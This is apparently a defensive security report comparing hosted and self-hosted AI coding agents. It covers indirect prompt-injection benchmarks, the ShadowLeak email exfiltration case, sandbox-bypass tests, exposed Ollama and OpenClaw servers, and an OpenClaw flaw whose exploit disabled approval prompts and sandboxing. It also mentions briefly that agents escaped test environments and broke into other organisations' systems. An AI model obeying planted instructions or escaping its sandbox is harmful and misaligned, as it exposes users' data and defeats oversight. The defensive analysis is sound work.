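An agent that reads strangers' bug reports also needs a model that ignores instructions hidden in them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the newest large test that includes both open-weight and closed models. In a public contest, 464 people planted instructions in emails, code files, web pages and other material that an agent would read. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply did not reveal it.

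The contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Both are closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model, fell between them at 4.8%. Across all models, 2.5% of attacks on coding agents succeeded, a lower rate than for other agents.

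Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model in the contest and two others, skipping image-based attacks for models that can't read images. The success rates are higher than in the contest because each of these attacks had already worked on at least one model.

| Model | Weights | Replayed attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
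| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without written reasoning | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with written reasoning | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

The open-weight models were generally weaker, but renting Nova or Gemini 2.5 Pro for its safety would have been a bad choice. How a model was trained seems to matter more than whether its weights are public. The contest was also harder on the models than real life would be. Contestants could see the agent's conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while an attacker filing a bug report would have to guess. Several companies whose models were tested helped design or sponsor the contest.

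All these models are now out of date. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model, gives newer figures. The team tested 11 open-weight models on office-style tasks and planted one fixed message, written as if it came from the user, in the material the models read. The team ran 949 attacks on each model in one set of tasks and 560 in another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed none of them, and Kimi K3 followed 0.2% in one set and none in the other. Beam followed 3.1% and 3.6%. At the high end, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed 33% and 39%, and Inkling 1T followed 43% and 45%.

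A short standing instruction to treat tool output as data, never as new orders, greatly reduced these rates. Inkling's fell to 1.1% and 4.6%, and Beam's to 0.3% and zero. A company can add such an instruction to its own harness in a few minutes.

A model that resists every attempt using one unchanging message may still be vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Reflection also hired Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, to attack Beam with a program that tries up to 200 variations per scenario. Few individual attempts worked, but the program could eventually succeed in most scenarios. The November tests show that the choice among open-weight models matters a great deal, but they included no closed models, so they don't show whether hosted models are still ahead.

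People in this debate still cite a September 2025 report by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using leading American models. DeepSeek has replaced that model several times since, so the result is of little use for a choice made today.

### What it costs

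Whether hosting is cheaper depends mostly on how often the agent runs. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Willison reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens sent to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million tokens it generates. GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same and Claude Opus 5.5 twice as much.

Suppose the agent sends the model a million tokens to repair one build, because the harness resends the growing conversation at every step, and the model writes 20,000. The repair costs $2.00 for input and $0.20 for output, or $2.20 in total. To run the same model privately, the company might rent eight graphics processors with 288 gigabytes of memory each, enough to hold the 1.5 terabytes of weights and the conversations. At an assumed $5 an hour each, the processors cost $40 an hour, or $29,200 for a 730-hour month, whether or not any build fails.

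At $2.20 a repair, the hosted model costs as much as the processors, $29,200 a month, at about 13,300 repairs a month, or more than 400 a day. A company with 50 failed builds a day would pay about $3,300 a month for the hosted model, roughly a ninth of the cost of the processors. Adding $10,000 a month for someone to look after the server raises the break-even to nearly 18,000 repairs. Without that staff cost, the break-even against Claude Opus 5.5 is about 6,600 repairs.

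The assumption about tokens matters more than any of these adjustments. Providers usually charge less for text they have just processed, and most of what the harness resends qualifies. If nine-tenths of the input cost a tenth of the normal price, a repair would cost 58 cents and the break-even would rise to about 50,000 repairs a month. A single server might not keep up with that load during working hours, when most of the company's builds fail.

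A smaller model such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would fit on one of these processors, at $3,650 a month, but hosts also charge less for small models, so the break-even point falls by less than the hardware bill does. The calculation also differs for a company that already owns suitable processors and leaves them idle at night. For most small users, though, on-premise AI is costly, as Gates (2026) says in *Running on-premise in an agentic world*. Gates's claim that it is also "quickly outdated" is less convincing, because a company can replace the weights on the same hardware whenever a better open-weight model of similar size appears.

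### Data that leaves from the provider's servers

When an agent runs at a provider, its traffic never crosses the customer's firewall. In September 2025 the security company Radware described ShadowLeak, an attack on users who had let ChatGPT's Deep Research agent read their Gmail accounts. The attacker sent an email with instructions hidden in its formatting. When the user later asked the agent to go through the inbox, the agent copied personal details into a web address and opened it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the employer's own network logs had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published it.

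On the private network described earlier, the firewall would have blocked the connection and the central log would have recorded the attempt. Providers can reply that they now offer the same control. For example, customers of Claude Managed Agents can restrict the sandbox to an allowlist, and Pluto Security tested how well this works.

The researchers created an agent that could contact only GitHub's API, then tried to bypass its sandbox's network restrictions. When they removed the proxy settings, name lookups stopped working. Direct connections to IP addresses timed out, as did connections to the internal address where cloud machines can often obtain credentials. When they copied the sandbox's proxy credential to another container, the proxy rejected it. Passwords in the vault never appeared inside the sandbox, which Pluto considers the service's best security feature. Few small companies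 would build protections this thorough.

The same tests found things that a customer couldn't learn from the settings page. Anthropic had added six hosts to the one that the researchers had allowed, including a test server and Sentry, an outside error-reporting service. The configuration that Anthropic returned to the customer didn't list them. Any program in the sandbox could read the complete list from the proxy pass, so an attacker who controlled the agent would know where to try sending data. The proxy also decrypts all traffic to inspect it, so Anthropic can read any password that a customer puts in a request instead of using the vault.

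Anthropic's quick-start instructions led to an even larger problem. When the researchers followed them, the resulting agent had all eight built-in tools, unrestricted internet access and permission to run everything except MCP server tools without asking. A company that rents an agent because it has no security staff is also unlikely to change these settings. Pluto tested an early public version and reported its findings to Anthropic, so some details may have changed, but comparisons of cloud hosting and private deployment should still use the settings people actually run.

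### One theft, many customers

A provider that holds the credentials of thousands of companies can lose them all at once. In August 2025, thieves stole the tokens that connected Salesloft's Drift chatbot to its customers' Salesforce accounts. They used the tokens for about ten days to copy data from those accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google's investigators estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations, and Palo Alto Networks was one of them. The victims' own passwords and login checks didn't stop the thieves, because each victim had already authorised the chatbot.

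Drift was a sales chatbot, but a hosted agent holds the same kind of tokens. A vault keeps them away from malicious code in the sandbox, but not from someone who breaks into the vault or steals the customer's master key for the service. According to Pluto Security, one such key controls all of an organisation's sessions and gives access to their complete histories. The customer can limit the damage by giving the agent a short-lived token for a single repository and having the code server accept it only from the provider's addresses.

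Shared software creates a similar risk without any theft of credentials. In October 2026, Willison described a flaw that Parameter Labs had found in how ChatGPT displays web pages made by its users. An attacker could share a link and steal the private data of any logged-in user who opened it, or act in that user's name. OpenAI repaired the flaw for everyone and paid a $5,000 reward. Customers had nothing to install, which is an advantage of cloud hosting, but the flaw had exposed all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

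### Retention and outages

A court can require a provider to keep conversations that a customer has deleted. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The duty to keep new conversations ended that autumn. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data, so providers can fairly say that business customers had a way to avoid the problem.

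Keeping no history is harder with an agent, because a long session can't resume after a crash without one. Customers of Claude Managed Agents can permanently delete a session, but they then lose the record they would need to investigate a theft. Pluto Security advises companies that rely on these records to archive sessions and restrict who can delete them. Companies that run agents on a private network must also choose between deleting sessions for privacy and keeping them as evidence.

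Providers also run out of capacity or suffer outages. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it didn't have enough computing power. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted many websites and services for most of a day. Losing a build-repair agent for a day is an inconvenience, since developers can fix the builds themselves, but losing an agent that handles emergencies would be more serious. Providers answer that they have spare machines and engineers on call at night, while a company with one model server has neither.

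### Who fails more often

These incidents don't show whether cloud hosting is more dangerous than private deployment. A breach at a provider becomes news because it affects many people and researchers look for such flaws, sometimes for a reward. A company that loses data from its own server may keep quiet or never notice. Counting known incidents would therefore make providers look worse than they are.

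A fair comparison needs a rate, such as thefts per thousand agents per year, for agents that do similar work with similar access. It also needs the amount of data lost, because one theft from a provider can involve as much data as hundreds of thefts from individual companies. Insurers could supply some of these figures if they recorded where each client's agent ran. They would have to adjust for the quality of each client's security staff, because organisations with good security staff are more likely to host their own systems, which would make private deployment look safer than it would be for everyone else.

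Experiments could give an answer sooner. Researchers could place false credentials in a few hundred hosted agents and a few hundred private ones, with their owners' consent, and see which credentials thieves tried to use. They could also hire the same testers to attack a random sample of both kinds, as configured by their owners, and record how many the testers broke into and how long the owners took to notice. Differences in patching speed are easier still to measure. For each serious flaw, researchers could count the days until half of the private installations had the fix and compare that with how long the provider took.

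Whoever collects the figures will have to decide in advance how to assign responsibility for failures. In July 2026, it came out that a customer of the sandbox provider Modal had published an access point without a login, which let anyone on the internet run code in sandboxes rented from Modal. Modal's chief technology officer, whom Willison quotes, said that the platform itself had not been compromised. The provider's isolation had held, but the customer's mistake happened on a hosted service, so a study that attributed it to the cloud would reach a different result from one that attributed it to the customer.

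## The case for splitting the agent between the organisation and a provider

An agent's parts carry different risks, so a company can run them in different places. Supporters of a split want the sandbox, credentials and private tool servers on the company's own network because these touch its files and internal systems. They would leave the model with a provider because it only reads and writes text, and few companies can run a leading model themselves. Red Hat, a business software company that has tested this arrangement with Claude, describes it as outsourcing the "thinking" while keeping the "doing" on the customer's infrastructure.

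A split would let the software company in the example use one of the best closed models without renting a $29,200-a-month server or storing a full copy of its repository at a provider. Its sandbox could use the internal package mirror directly, and its existing firewall and logs would cover the agent's commands. Credentials are another reason for a split because, according to VentureBeat, they pass through the agent in most deployments, so an attacker who hijacks the agent gets them too.

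*Run cloud agents in your own infrastructure*, by Bazzi, announces a split version of the agents sold by the code editor company Cursor. Bazzi writes that many firms in regulated industries can't let code or secrets leave their environment, and that some had taken engineers off other work to build and maintain their own coding agents. One customer, the financial services company Money Forward, was preparing to let nearly 1,000 engineers start Cursor's agents from Slack.

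### A worker that collects tool calls

Suppose a build has failed on a test of invoice totals, and the model's next step is to read `billing/rounding.py`, a 300-line file. With Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes, introduced in May 2026, the build server has already created a session through Anthropic's API and set it to run in the company's environment. Anthropic queued the session. The worker inside the company checked the queue for work, claimed the session and downloaded the agent's skills (instructions for particular jobs) and memory stores (notes from earlier sessions).

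The model, running at Anthropic, now requests the command `cat billing/rounding.py`, which prints the file. The worker receives the request over a connection it opened itself, runs the command and posts the 300 lines back. Anthropic's harness adds them to the conversation and sends the conversation to the model, which can then request an edit. If no worker is running, the session waits in the queue.

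The rest of the repository stays on the company's disk. Anthropic keeps the session history, including the 300 lines, and the memory stores with their earlier versions. The agent's notes about the code therefore stay with Anthropic after the sandbox is gone.

Cursor's product works in nearly the same way. According to Cursor's *Team Pools*, the worker runs commands, file edits and browser actions inside the customer's network, while Cursor's cloud runs the loop. Cursor's *Self-Hosted Machines* says that Cursor is not on-prem.

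Cursor lists two things that leave the network: the parts of files the model reads, and artifacts such as screenshots and videos, which the worker uploads so that people can view them with the proposed change. A copy of Cursor's documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026) also lists command output, differences between file versions, and information about the worker. For the build-repair agent, command output matters as much as files, because a failing test may print customer records.

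Customers also need to check how Cursor connects to their tool servers, because not all tools run on the worker. An MCP server that the worker starts as a local program runs inside the network, but Cursor's own backend contacts any MCP server with a web address.

### A tunnel to internal tools

A company may leave the sandbox at Anthropic but still want the agent to use an internal bug tracker or database. MCP tunnels, which Anthropic introduced alongside self-hosted sandboxes, allow this. The company runs a connector from the network company Cloudflare and a proxy from Anthropic. The connector opens a connection to Cloudflare's network and keeps it open.

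To read `billing/rounding.py` this way, the company would need a private MCP server with a tool for fetching files from the repository. When the model calls that tool, Anthropic sends the request to Cloudflare, which sends it down the open connection. The connector passes it to the proxy, which decrypts it, checks that the destination is in a permitted range of internal addresses and forwards it to the MCP server. The 300 lines return by the same route.

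Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes three layers of protection. The outer layer uses encryption and identity checks to keep strangers from using the tunnel. The inner layer encrypts requests between Anthropic and the company's proxy, so Cloudflare carries them but can't read them. Cloudflare can still see the connector's internet address, a fingerprint of the machine, and the timing and volume of traffic. Third, because the tunnel doesn't log in to the MCP servers, each server should require its own login through OAuth, a standard way of granting a program limited access.

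As with the worker, "outbound-only" describes which side opened the connection. But the requests travel from Anthropic toward the customer's network, according to Anthropic's *Architecture and components*.

OpenAI has a similar product, *Secure MCP Tunnel*, which uses a queue. A program inside the network fetches waiting requests from OpenAI, forwards each one to the private MCP server and posts the answer back. It can also call ordinary internal web services, but only at the addresses and with the methods that the customer has listed. The tunnel doesn't record individual requests as events in ChatGPT's compliance logs, though the usual records of app use are still kept. A company that wants a complete record should keep one at the MCP server.

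Anthropic still classes its tunnels as a research preview. It doesn't guarantee uptime and may withdraw them at any time, so the build-repair agent should have a fallback if it uses one. A company that already runs a worker can easily provide this by having the worker offer the MCP server's functions as custom tools.

### Everything inside except the model

In self-hosted Claude Managed Agents, the November private beta, the company also runs the harness and stores the history. Its build server creates the session on the company's server, `cma-server`. The harness there sends the conversation to the model, receives the request for `billing/rounding.py` and passes it to a worker. The 300 lines go into the company's PostgreSQL database, and the harness sends the whole conversation, including those lines, to the model.

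Staff can sign in through the company's identity system, and passwords can stay in its secrets manager. According to KIberblick, which cites Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs. The company chooses whether to send model calls to Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, either directly or through its own gateway.

The three arrangements put the boundary in different places.

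| | Self-hosted sandbox | MCP tunnel | Self-hosted Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes in | Tool call, skills, memory stores | Request to an MCP server | Model's reply, which may contain a tool call |
| Goes out | Result of the tool call | MCP server's answer | Whole conversation, including every tool result so far |
| Stays inside | Unread files, repository token | Whatever the MCP server doesn't return | Unread files, all credentials, stored history |
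| Keeps the session history | Anthropic | Anthropic | The company |

The 300 lines leave the organisation's network in every case, because the model can't correct a file without receiving its text. Sending the calls through Amazon instead of Anthropic can only change who receives the text, and it doesn't always keep the text from Anthropic. When customers run Claude Code on their own machines, they can direct its model requests to Amazon or Google, but Anthropic still receives the session content.

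The earlier cost estimate also gives a rough idea of how much text the provider receives. It assumed that the harness sends a million tokens to repair one build, mostly by resending the same conversation. If the conversation grows steadily over 40 model calls, it ends at about 50,000 tokens, or 200 kilobytes at four characters a token. The provider therefore receives at most 0.4% of a 50-megabyte repository in one repair. But at 50 repairs a day, it receives 10 megabytes a day, which adds up to the size of the repository in five days. Much of this would be build logs and files it had seen before, but the agent would eventually read most of the code that developers change often.

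### The terms on which text leaves

How much a provider accumulates depends on how long it keeps each conversation. Some organisations have a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic, under which it doesn't keep their prompts and replies after answering. Hosted Managed Agents fall outside these agreements because Anthropic keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. Moving only the sandbox doesn't change this. Self-hosting the service brings Managed Agents under the agreement, because the organisation stores the transcripts and its normal agreement covers the model calls. Vonk concludes that an organisation has to host the service itself to get this coverage. Claude Code's self-hosted version isn't available to organisations with zero data retention agreements.

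If the company sends its model calls directly to Anthropic, the server attaches identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment to each call. They contain no names or content, but Anthropic can tell from them when the server created each session, agent and environment, and how much each agent is used. No setting turns them off, though the server doesn't send them to other providers. They reveal much less than the conversation sent with them, but a security review should list them.

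A default setting for refusals could matter more to the build-repair agent. When one of Anthropic's safety filters declines a request, the server passes it to another, possibly less capable, Claude model. Anthropic chooses that model, and the session record shows the switch, but nobody is notified. A repair to code that checks passwords might look enough like an attack to trigger the filter, and the company would then receive a patch from a model it had never tested. Setting `inference.model_fallback` to `false` prevents this, and the build would wait for a developer instead.

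Companies that need their data to stay in the European Union have to arrange this separately. KIberblick explains that Anthropic's option for choosing where the model runs works only for calls sent directly to Anthropic. Customers of Amazon or Google choose a region through those providers.

All these details come from Anthropic's documentation. Vonk compared the documentation with the announcement but hasn't run the beta, and so couldn't measure what the server sends. A company in the beta could check this by routing model calls through its own gateway and recording them.

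### Who secures what

The organisation takes on more work with each part of the agent it moves onto its own network. Anthropic's *Security model* lists the duties of customers who host their own sandboxes, and KIberblick describes what customers take on when they host the whole service.

| Task | Self-hosted sandbox | Self-hosted Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Run and secure the model | Anthropic | Chosen model provider |
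| Update the harness and server | Anthropic | Company |
| Keep separate clients' sessions apart | Anthropic, except inside the sandbox | Company |
| Build and harden the sandbox | Company | Company |
| Restrict outbound traffic | Company | Company |
| Protect credentials | Company, except those in Anthropic's vault | Company |
| Store the session history | Anthropic | Company |
| Delete old sessions | Company | Company |
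| Watch for unusual use | Both | Company |

Anthropic doesn't inspect the customer's sandbox image, so it can't detect malware planted in it. It may notice unusual use but can't know that a customer's key has leaked. Commands in the sandbox run with the worker's permissions, which the customer has to limit. A worker that crashes may leave behind a copy of the memory stores, which the customer has to find and delete.

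The self-hosted server never deletes sessions based on their age, so a company that sets no deletion schedule will build up an archive of everything its agents have read.

A company that uses a tunnel also has to protect its keys and tokens, renew the server certificate, set up OAuth on each MCP server and restrict what the proxy can contact. If it suspects a break-in, Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* advises it to stop the two programs, detach the MCP servers from any sessions, archive the tunnel so that its token stops working, and tell Anthropic. The company should then replace the tokens that those servers issued and read the logs before opening a new tunnel.

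The self-hosted service reportedly also has a deadline. On 13 November, the technology news site The New Stack reported in a headline that customers have "8 hours to act if it flags a safety risk in the software". In *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, Owen (2026) takes "it" to mean Anthropic and notes that the headline doesn't define a safety risk. Acting could mean installing an update, turning off a feature or stopping every agent, and the penalty for missing the deadline is also unclear.

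If the duty works as the headline suggests, a warning sent at 11 p.m. on a Friday would expire at 7 a.m. on Saturday, so the company would need someone on call with the authority to stop the agents. A bank probably has such a person already, but a company with a few developers probably doesn't and might do better to host only the sandbox and let Anthropic update the rest.

KIberblick reports that the self-hosted service also can't start agents on a schedule or send automatic notifications to other programs, and that customers can't transfer existing agents and sessions to it. The build server could still start each repair through the API. A company that wants to keep clients or levels of trust apart needs a separate installation for each.

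### Whether "inside" is the right word

Vonk objects to Anthropic's phrase "inside your security perimeter" and points out that the model calls carry "the agent's entire working memory, not just the question", including files, command output and web pages. An allowlist controls which sites the agent can contact but does not affect what the harness sends to the model. The customer also takes over responsibility for the agent while still depending on a vendor for the model. Vonk advises public bodies to state this in their data protection assessments.

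Other vendors use the phrase even more loosely. Cursor's *Governed Cloud Agents for private code and internal services* promises to "keep your code inside your perimeter, while Cursor operates the hosts", though the agents it describes run on Cursor's machines. In the announcement of the self-hosted version, Bazzi writes that the codebase never leaves the customer's environment, then explains that the results of tool calls are sent back to Cursor. The files the agent reads therefore leave the environment, even if the complete codebase may not. The term "self-hosted" can also mislead, because Anthropic lets customers rent the sandbox from companies such as Daytona or Vercel. The sales software company Clay, for example, runs an agent on Daytona's machines.

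In its announcement, Anthropic lists the harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history as the parts the customer hosts, and explains where model requests go, so it can reply that it never said the model would move. Keeping those parts inside the network is valuable. For example, the model can work without the repository token, so a split can keep the token away from the provider entirely.

This works only if the token stays out of the sandbox. Otherwise a command can print it, and the worker will send it to the provider as an ordinary tool result. Anthropic's credential proxy covers only MCP tools and "supported API calls", so Pogorelec recommends checking how the agent logs in to any other service before it goes live.

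How well a split protects data therefore depends on whether the model needs to read it. A split can protect passwords completely and source code partly. It hardly protects the bug reports, because the agent's job is to read them, and they may contain customers' names and account details. The company has to trust the provider with everything the agent reads, unless the provider uses confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data from whoever operates the machine. A split helps a great deal if the company mainly fears a credential theft like the one at Drift, but it doesn't solve the problem of a dishonest employee at the provider reading the company's code.

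### If the provider is compromised

Anthropic says the self-hosted version of Claude Code "never connects into your network", and Cursor makes the same promise. However, the worker still runs whatever commands arrive over the connection it opened.

An attacker who took control of Anthropic's work queue could send the worker any shell command, and the worker would run it and return the output. The attacker could copy the repository, read every password available to the worker's account and try to contact other machines on the network. The only traffic visible at the firewall would be encrypted traffic to Anthropic, which the company has to allow for the agent to work. Anthropic also keeps the main session history, so the attacker might be able to alter it. The company would need its own log of the worker's commands to find out what had happened.

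A tunnel gives an attacker less freedom, because they could call only the tools that the MCP servers offer and the proxy would reject internal addresses outside its permitted range. OAuth wouldn't help much if the attacker could also use the login tokens in Anthropic's vault. The damage would then depend on the tools. A server that only searches bug reports would expose only those reports, while one that accepts any database query could expose the whole database.

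With self-hosted Managed Agents, an attacker at the model's host controls the model's replies, some of which the company's harness turns into commands. The attacker could ask for a password file and read its contents in the next model call. But they would have to wait for the company to start a session, whereas an attacker who controls the queue can start one at any time. The company's own database would also contain a record of every command.

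An attacker may not need to break into the provider if they can steal the master key that Pluto Security warned about. Customers of self-hosted sandboxes use this key to start sessions. With it, an attacker could start a session in the company's environment from anywhere, and the company's worker would collect it and carry it out. Anthropic tells customers to keep the key off the worker's machine, where the agent's commands could read it.

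The worker has a different key, which lets it take tasks from the queue and post results. A thief with that key could read the company's tasks and feed the model false results. If the company notices, it can revoke the key, and the thief's next request will fail.

Moving the sandbox inside therefore adds a risk that its supporters seldom mention, because a self-hosted worker gives an attacker at Anthropic a machine inside the company. When the whole agent runs at Anthropic without a tunnel, that attacker can steal the copy of the repository and misuse the token, but has no such machine. The company can limit the damage by putting the worker on a separate network segment that can reach only the package mirror, the credential proxy and Anthropic, like the one described for private deployments. It should also run the worker under an account with few permissions, give it only the files for the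 current repair, and have a developer review each change before it reaches customers. With those limits, an attacker who controlled the provider could still steal the code, but would have much more trouble reaching the payroll database.

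## Do private agents stay unreachable from the internet?

The case for a private network depends on strangers being unable to connect to the agent. Two of the agent's programs wait for connections: the model server, such as Ollama or vLLM, and the harness, whose control page lets staff start and inspect runs. A stranger who reaches the model server may be able to use the model for free or read other people's prompts. A stranger who takes over the control page can use everything the agent can. Researchers have searched the internet for both programs since 2025 and found tens of thousands of them.

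### One changed setting

A server program accepts connections at a particular address and port. By default, Ollama uses port 11434 at 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which a computer uses to contact itself. Only programs on the same machine can connect to that address, so other computers can't use the model, even if they are on the same network.

A company that buys an expensive graphics processor usually wants to share it among its staff. The Ollama documentation says to do this by setting the variable `OLLAMA_HOST` to `0.0.0.0` and restarting Ollama, which makes the model server accept connections on all of the machine's network interfaces. In an office, the router normally gives machines addresses that work only inside the local network, so colleagues can connect but outsiders can't. But a rented cloud server often has a public address, so the same setting opens the model server to the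 whole internet unless a firewall blocks the port.

Ollama's local interface has no login. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that anyone who finds an open port can list, use, download, copy or create models. A login was unnecessary while only local programs could connect, but changing the address Ollama listens on doesn't add one.

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) and Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describe Ollama as public by default, which contradicts Ollama's documentation. Docker, a program for running containers, may explain the disagreement. The documentation includes a Docker command that publishes Ollama's port, and Docker normally accepts connections to a published port from any network. Someone who copies that command can expose the server without changing `OLLAMA_HOST`.

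### How many model servers are open

The longest scan of Ollama is *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet and sells the data. Over 293 days, the scan recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

Most of those hosts were open only briefly. The researchers saw 36% of them just once. About 13%, or some 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Some one-time sightings were probably short experiments, and others may have been home computers counted twice because their internet address had changed. The hosts that kept appearing matter more to an attacker, who can come back to them.

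More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk when combined with a missing login. But Ollama doesn't run tools itself, so a stranger who prompts such a server gets back only a request to call a tool, and the 48% mostly reflects which models people had downloaded. The danger is real where the exposed program runs tools itself, as a harness does, or answers questions from internal documents. SentinelLABS saw combinations of models that suggest document search, but a list of models can't show which documents can be searched.

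Counts of open Ollama servers in 2025 range from 1,500 to 175,108, depending on the method. Hou and colleagues found 155,423 Ollama services in April 2025 using FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. They sent requests without a login to a sample of 384, and 309 responded. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports 21,100 hosts on one day that September. Many of them ran dozens of unrelated services, which suggested they were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. Removing hosts with more than 45 services left about 10,600, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test prompts.

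In the newest scan, on 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers, and 4,209 of them (54.8%) had traces of outsiders in their lists of models. According to Cornelißen, 3,091 carried markers with names such as `zzvitals-beacon`, and 1,817 had models loaded from a bare internet address. The true share is probably higher, since an outsider who only sends prompts adds nothing to the list.

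Rapid7 may have searched differently, so the lower total doesn't show that owners have become more careful. Censys reported in July that the number of exposed AI tools it could see had risen by more than 60% in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*).

Strangers find an open server quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated badly configured model servers, including Ollama and vLLM. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. In four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests only sought information about the server, such as its version number or list of models, and about 6% of the addresses asked a model to write anything. Lenhard's company sells fraud detection and so has a commercial interest in such findings,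 but the result is plausible, and opening a port even for an afternoon's test is therefore a bad idea.

### Why the OpenClaw counts differ

An exposed control page is usually worse than an exposed model server. MITRE (2026), a research non-profit that catalogues attacks, describes a researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages on the public internet in January. The researcher read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file, then used the chat window to get full control of the container.

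Several groups then tried to count these pages. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 at the end of January. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports more than 30,000, based on daily scans by the security company Bitsight. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* covers a count by SecurityScorecard, another security company. SecurityScorecard's running total later passed 135,000, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

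Counts of internet-facing OpenClaw instances differed most in late March. Etay Maor of Cato Networks searched Censys during an interview and found almost 500,000, according to the news site Claw Times. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) also used Censys but reported 63,070.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Search for two page titles |
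| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Daily scans of the default port, added together |
| Early February | Techzine | 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses | Search for the page's icon |
| Late March | Claw Times | Almost 500,000 | Live search in Censys |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Hosts that answered a probe that day |

The counts differ partly because they were made on different dates, and the number of visible instances rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. The project also changed its name twice that week. Censys's published search looked for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed pages with the latest name. SecurityScorecard's first search, also by title, found 24,034 instances. Its search for the small icon that browsers show next to the title found 40,214, though only 23,505 of these had an active control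 panel.

One address can host several instances on different ports, so 28,663 addresses could have 40,214 instances. Bitsight checked only OpenClaw's default port, so it missed instances on other ports. It also counted every distinct instance it saw over thirteen days, including many that had gone offline before the last scan.

Neither dates nor addresses can explain the eightfold gap between Maor's and CyberDesserts' counts in late March. Maor's search may have included old records or pages that only resembled OpenClaw's. CyberDesserts' figure of 63,070 is better documented, because it includes only machines that replied on the day of the count.

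These totals don't measure how many agents a stranger could take over. Censys found that most control pages could not be used without a token, but Cruz notes that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token. Versions from before the last name change could run without a login, and people were still installing them in February.

### A proxy that makes strangers look local

Many programs trust connections from their own machine more than connections from elsewhere. OpenClaw did too, and some owners unknowingly defeated its check on where a connection came from.

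In Cruz's account, an owner rents a cloud server, installs OpenClaw and tries to open its control page from home. The page rejects the connection because it is neither encrypted nor local. The owner then installs a reverse proxy, a program such as nginx that accepts requests from the internet and forwards them to another program. The proxy runs on the same server as OpenClaw, so OpenClaw receives every request from 127.0.0.1 and can't distinguish the owner from a stranger. In the worst case, anyone who visits the proxy can control the agent without logging in.

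The same mistake is easy to make with Ollama. Its documentation gives a sample nginx configuration that accepts web requests and passes them to Ollama's local port without requiring a login. An administrator who later checks Ollama's address setting will still see 127.0.0.1 and may conclude that the server is private.

Requiring a login from everyone, including connections that appear to be local, fixes this. The proxy can also add the visitor's real address to each request, as long as the program behind it is set to accept that information only from the proxy. The company with the build-repair agent should also test from outside, for example by using a phone on mobile data, with the VPN off, to try each of its public addresses and domain names. The connection tests inside the sandbox wouldn't reveal this fault, because they check only whether traffic can get out.

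### Through the user's browser

An attacker can sometimes reach an agent that no outsider can connect to, by going through its owner's web browser. The best-documented case is CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw. (The letters refer to a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number.)

OpenClaw's control page runs in the browser and connects to the Gateway, the program that controls the agent. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that a link to the page could include the Gateway's address, and the page would connect to that address without asking the user. An attacker could therefore send the user a link containing the address of the attacker's own server. If the user clicked it, the page would connect to that server and send it the login token.

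The attacker now had the token but couldn't connect to the Gateway, which accepted only local connections. The user's browser could connect because it was running on the same computer. A script on the attacker's web page opened a connection from the browser to the Gateway, logged in with the stolen token and changed the agent's settings. It turned off requests for user approval, moved commands out of the sandbox and ran one directly on the computer. MITRE says all this took milliseconds after the click.

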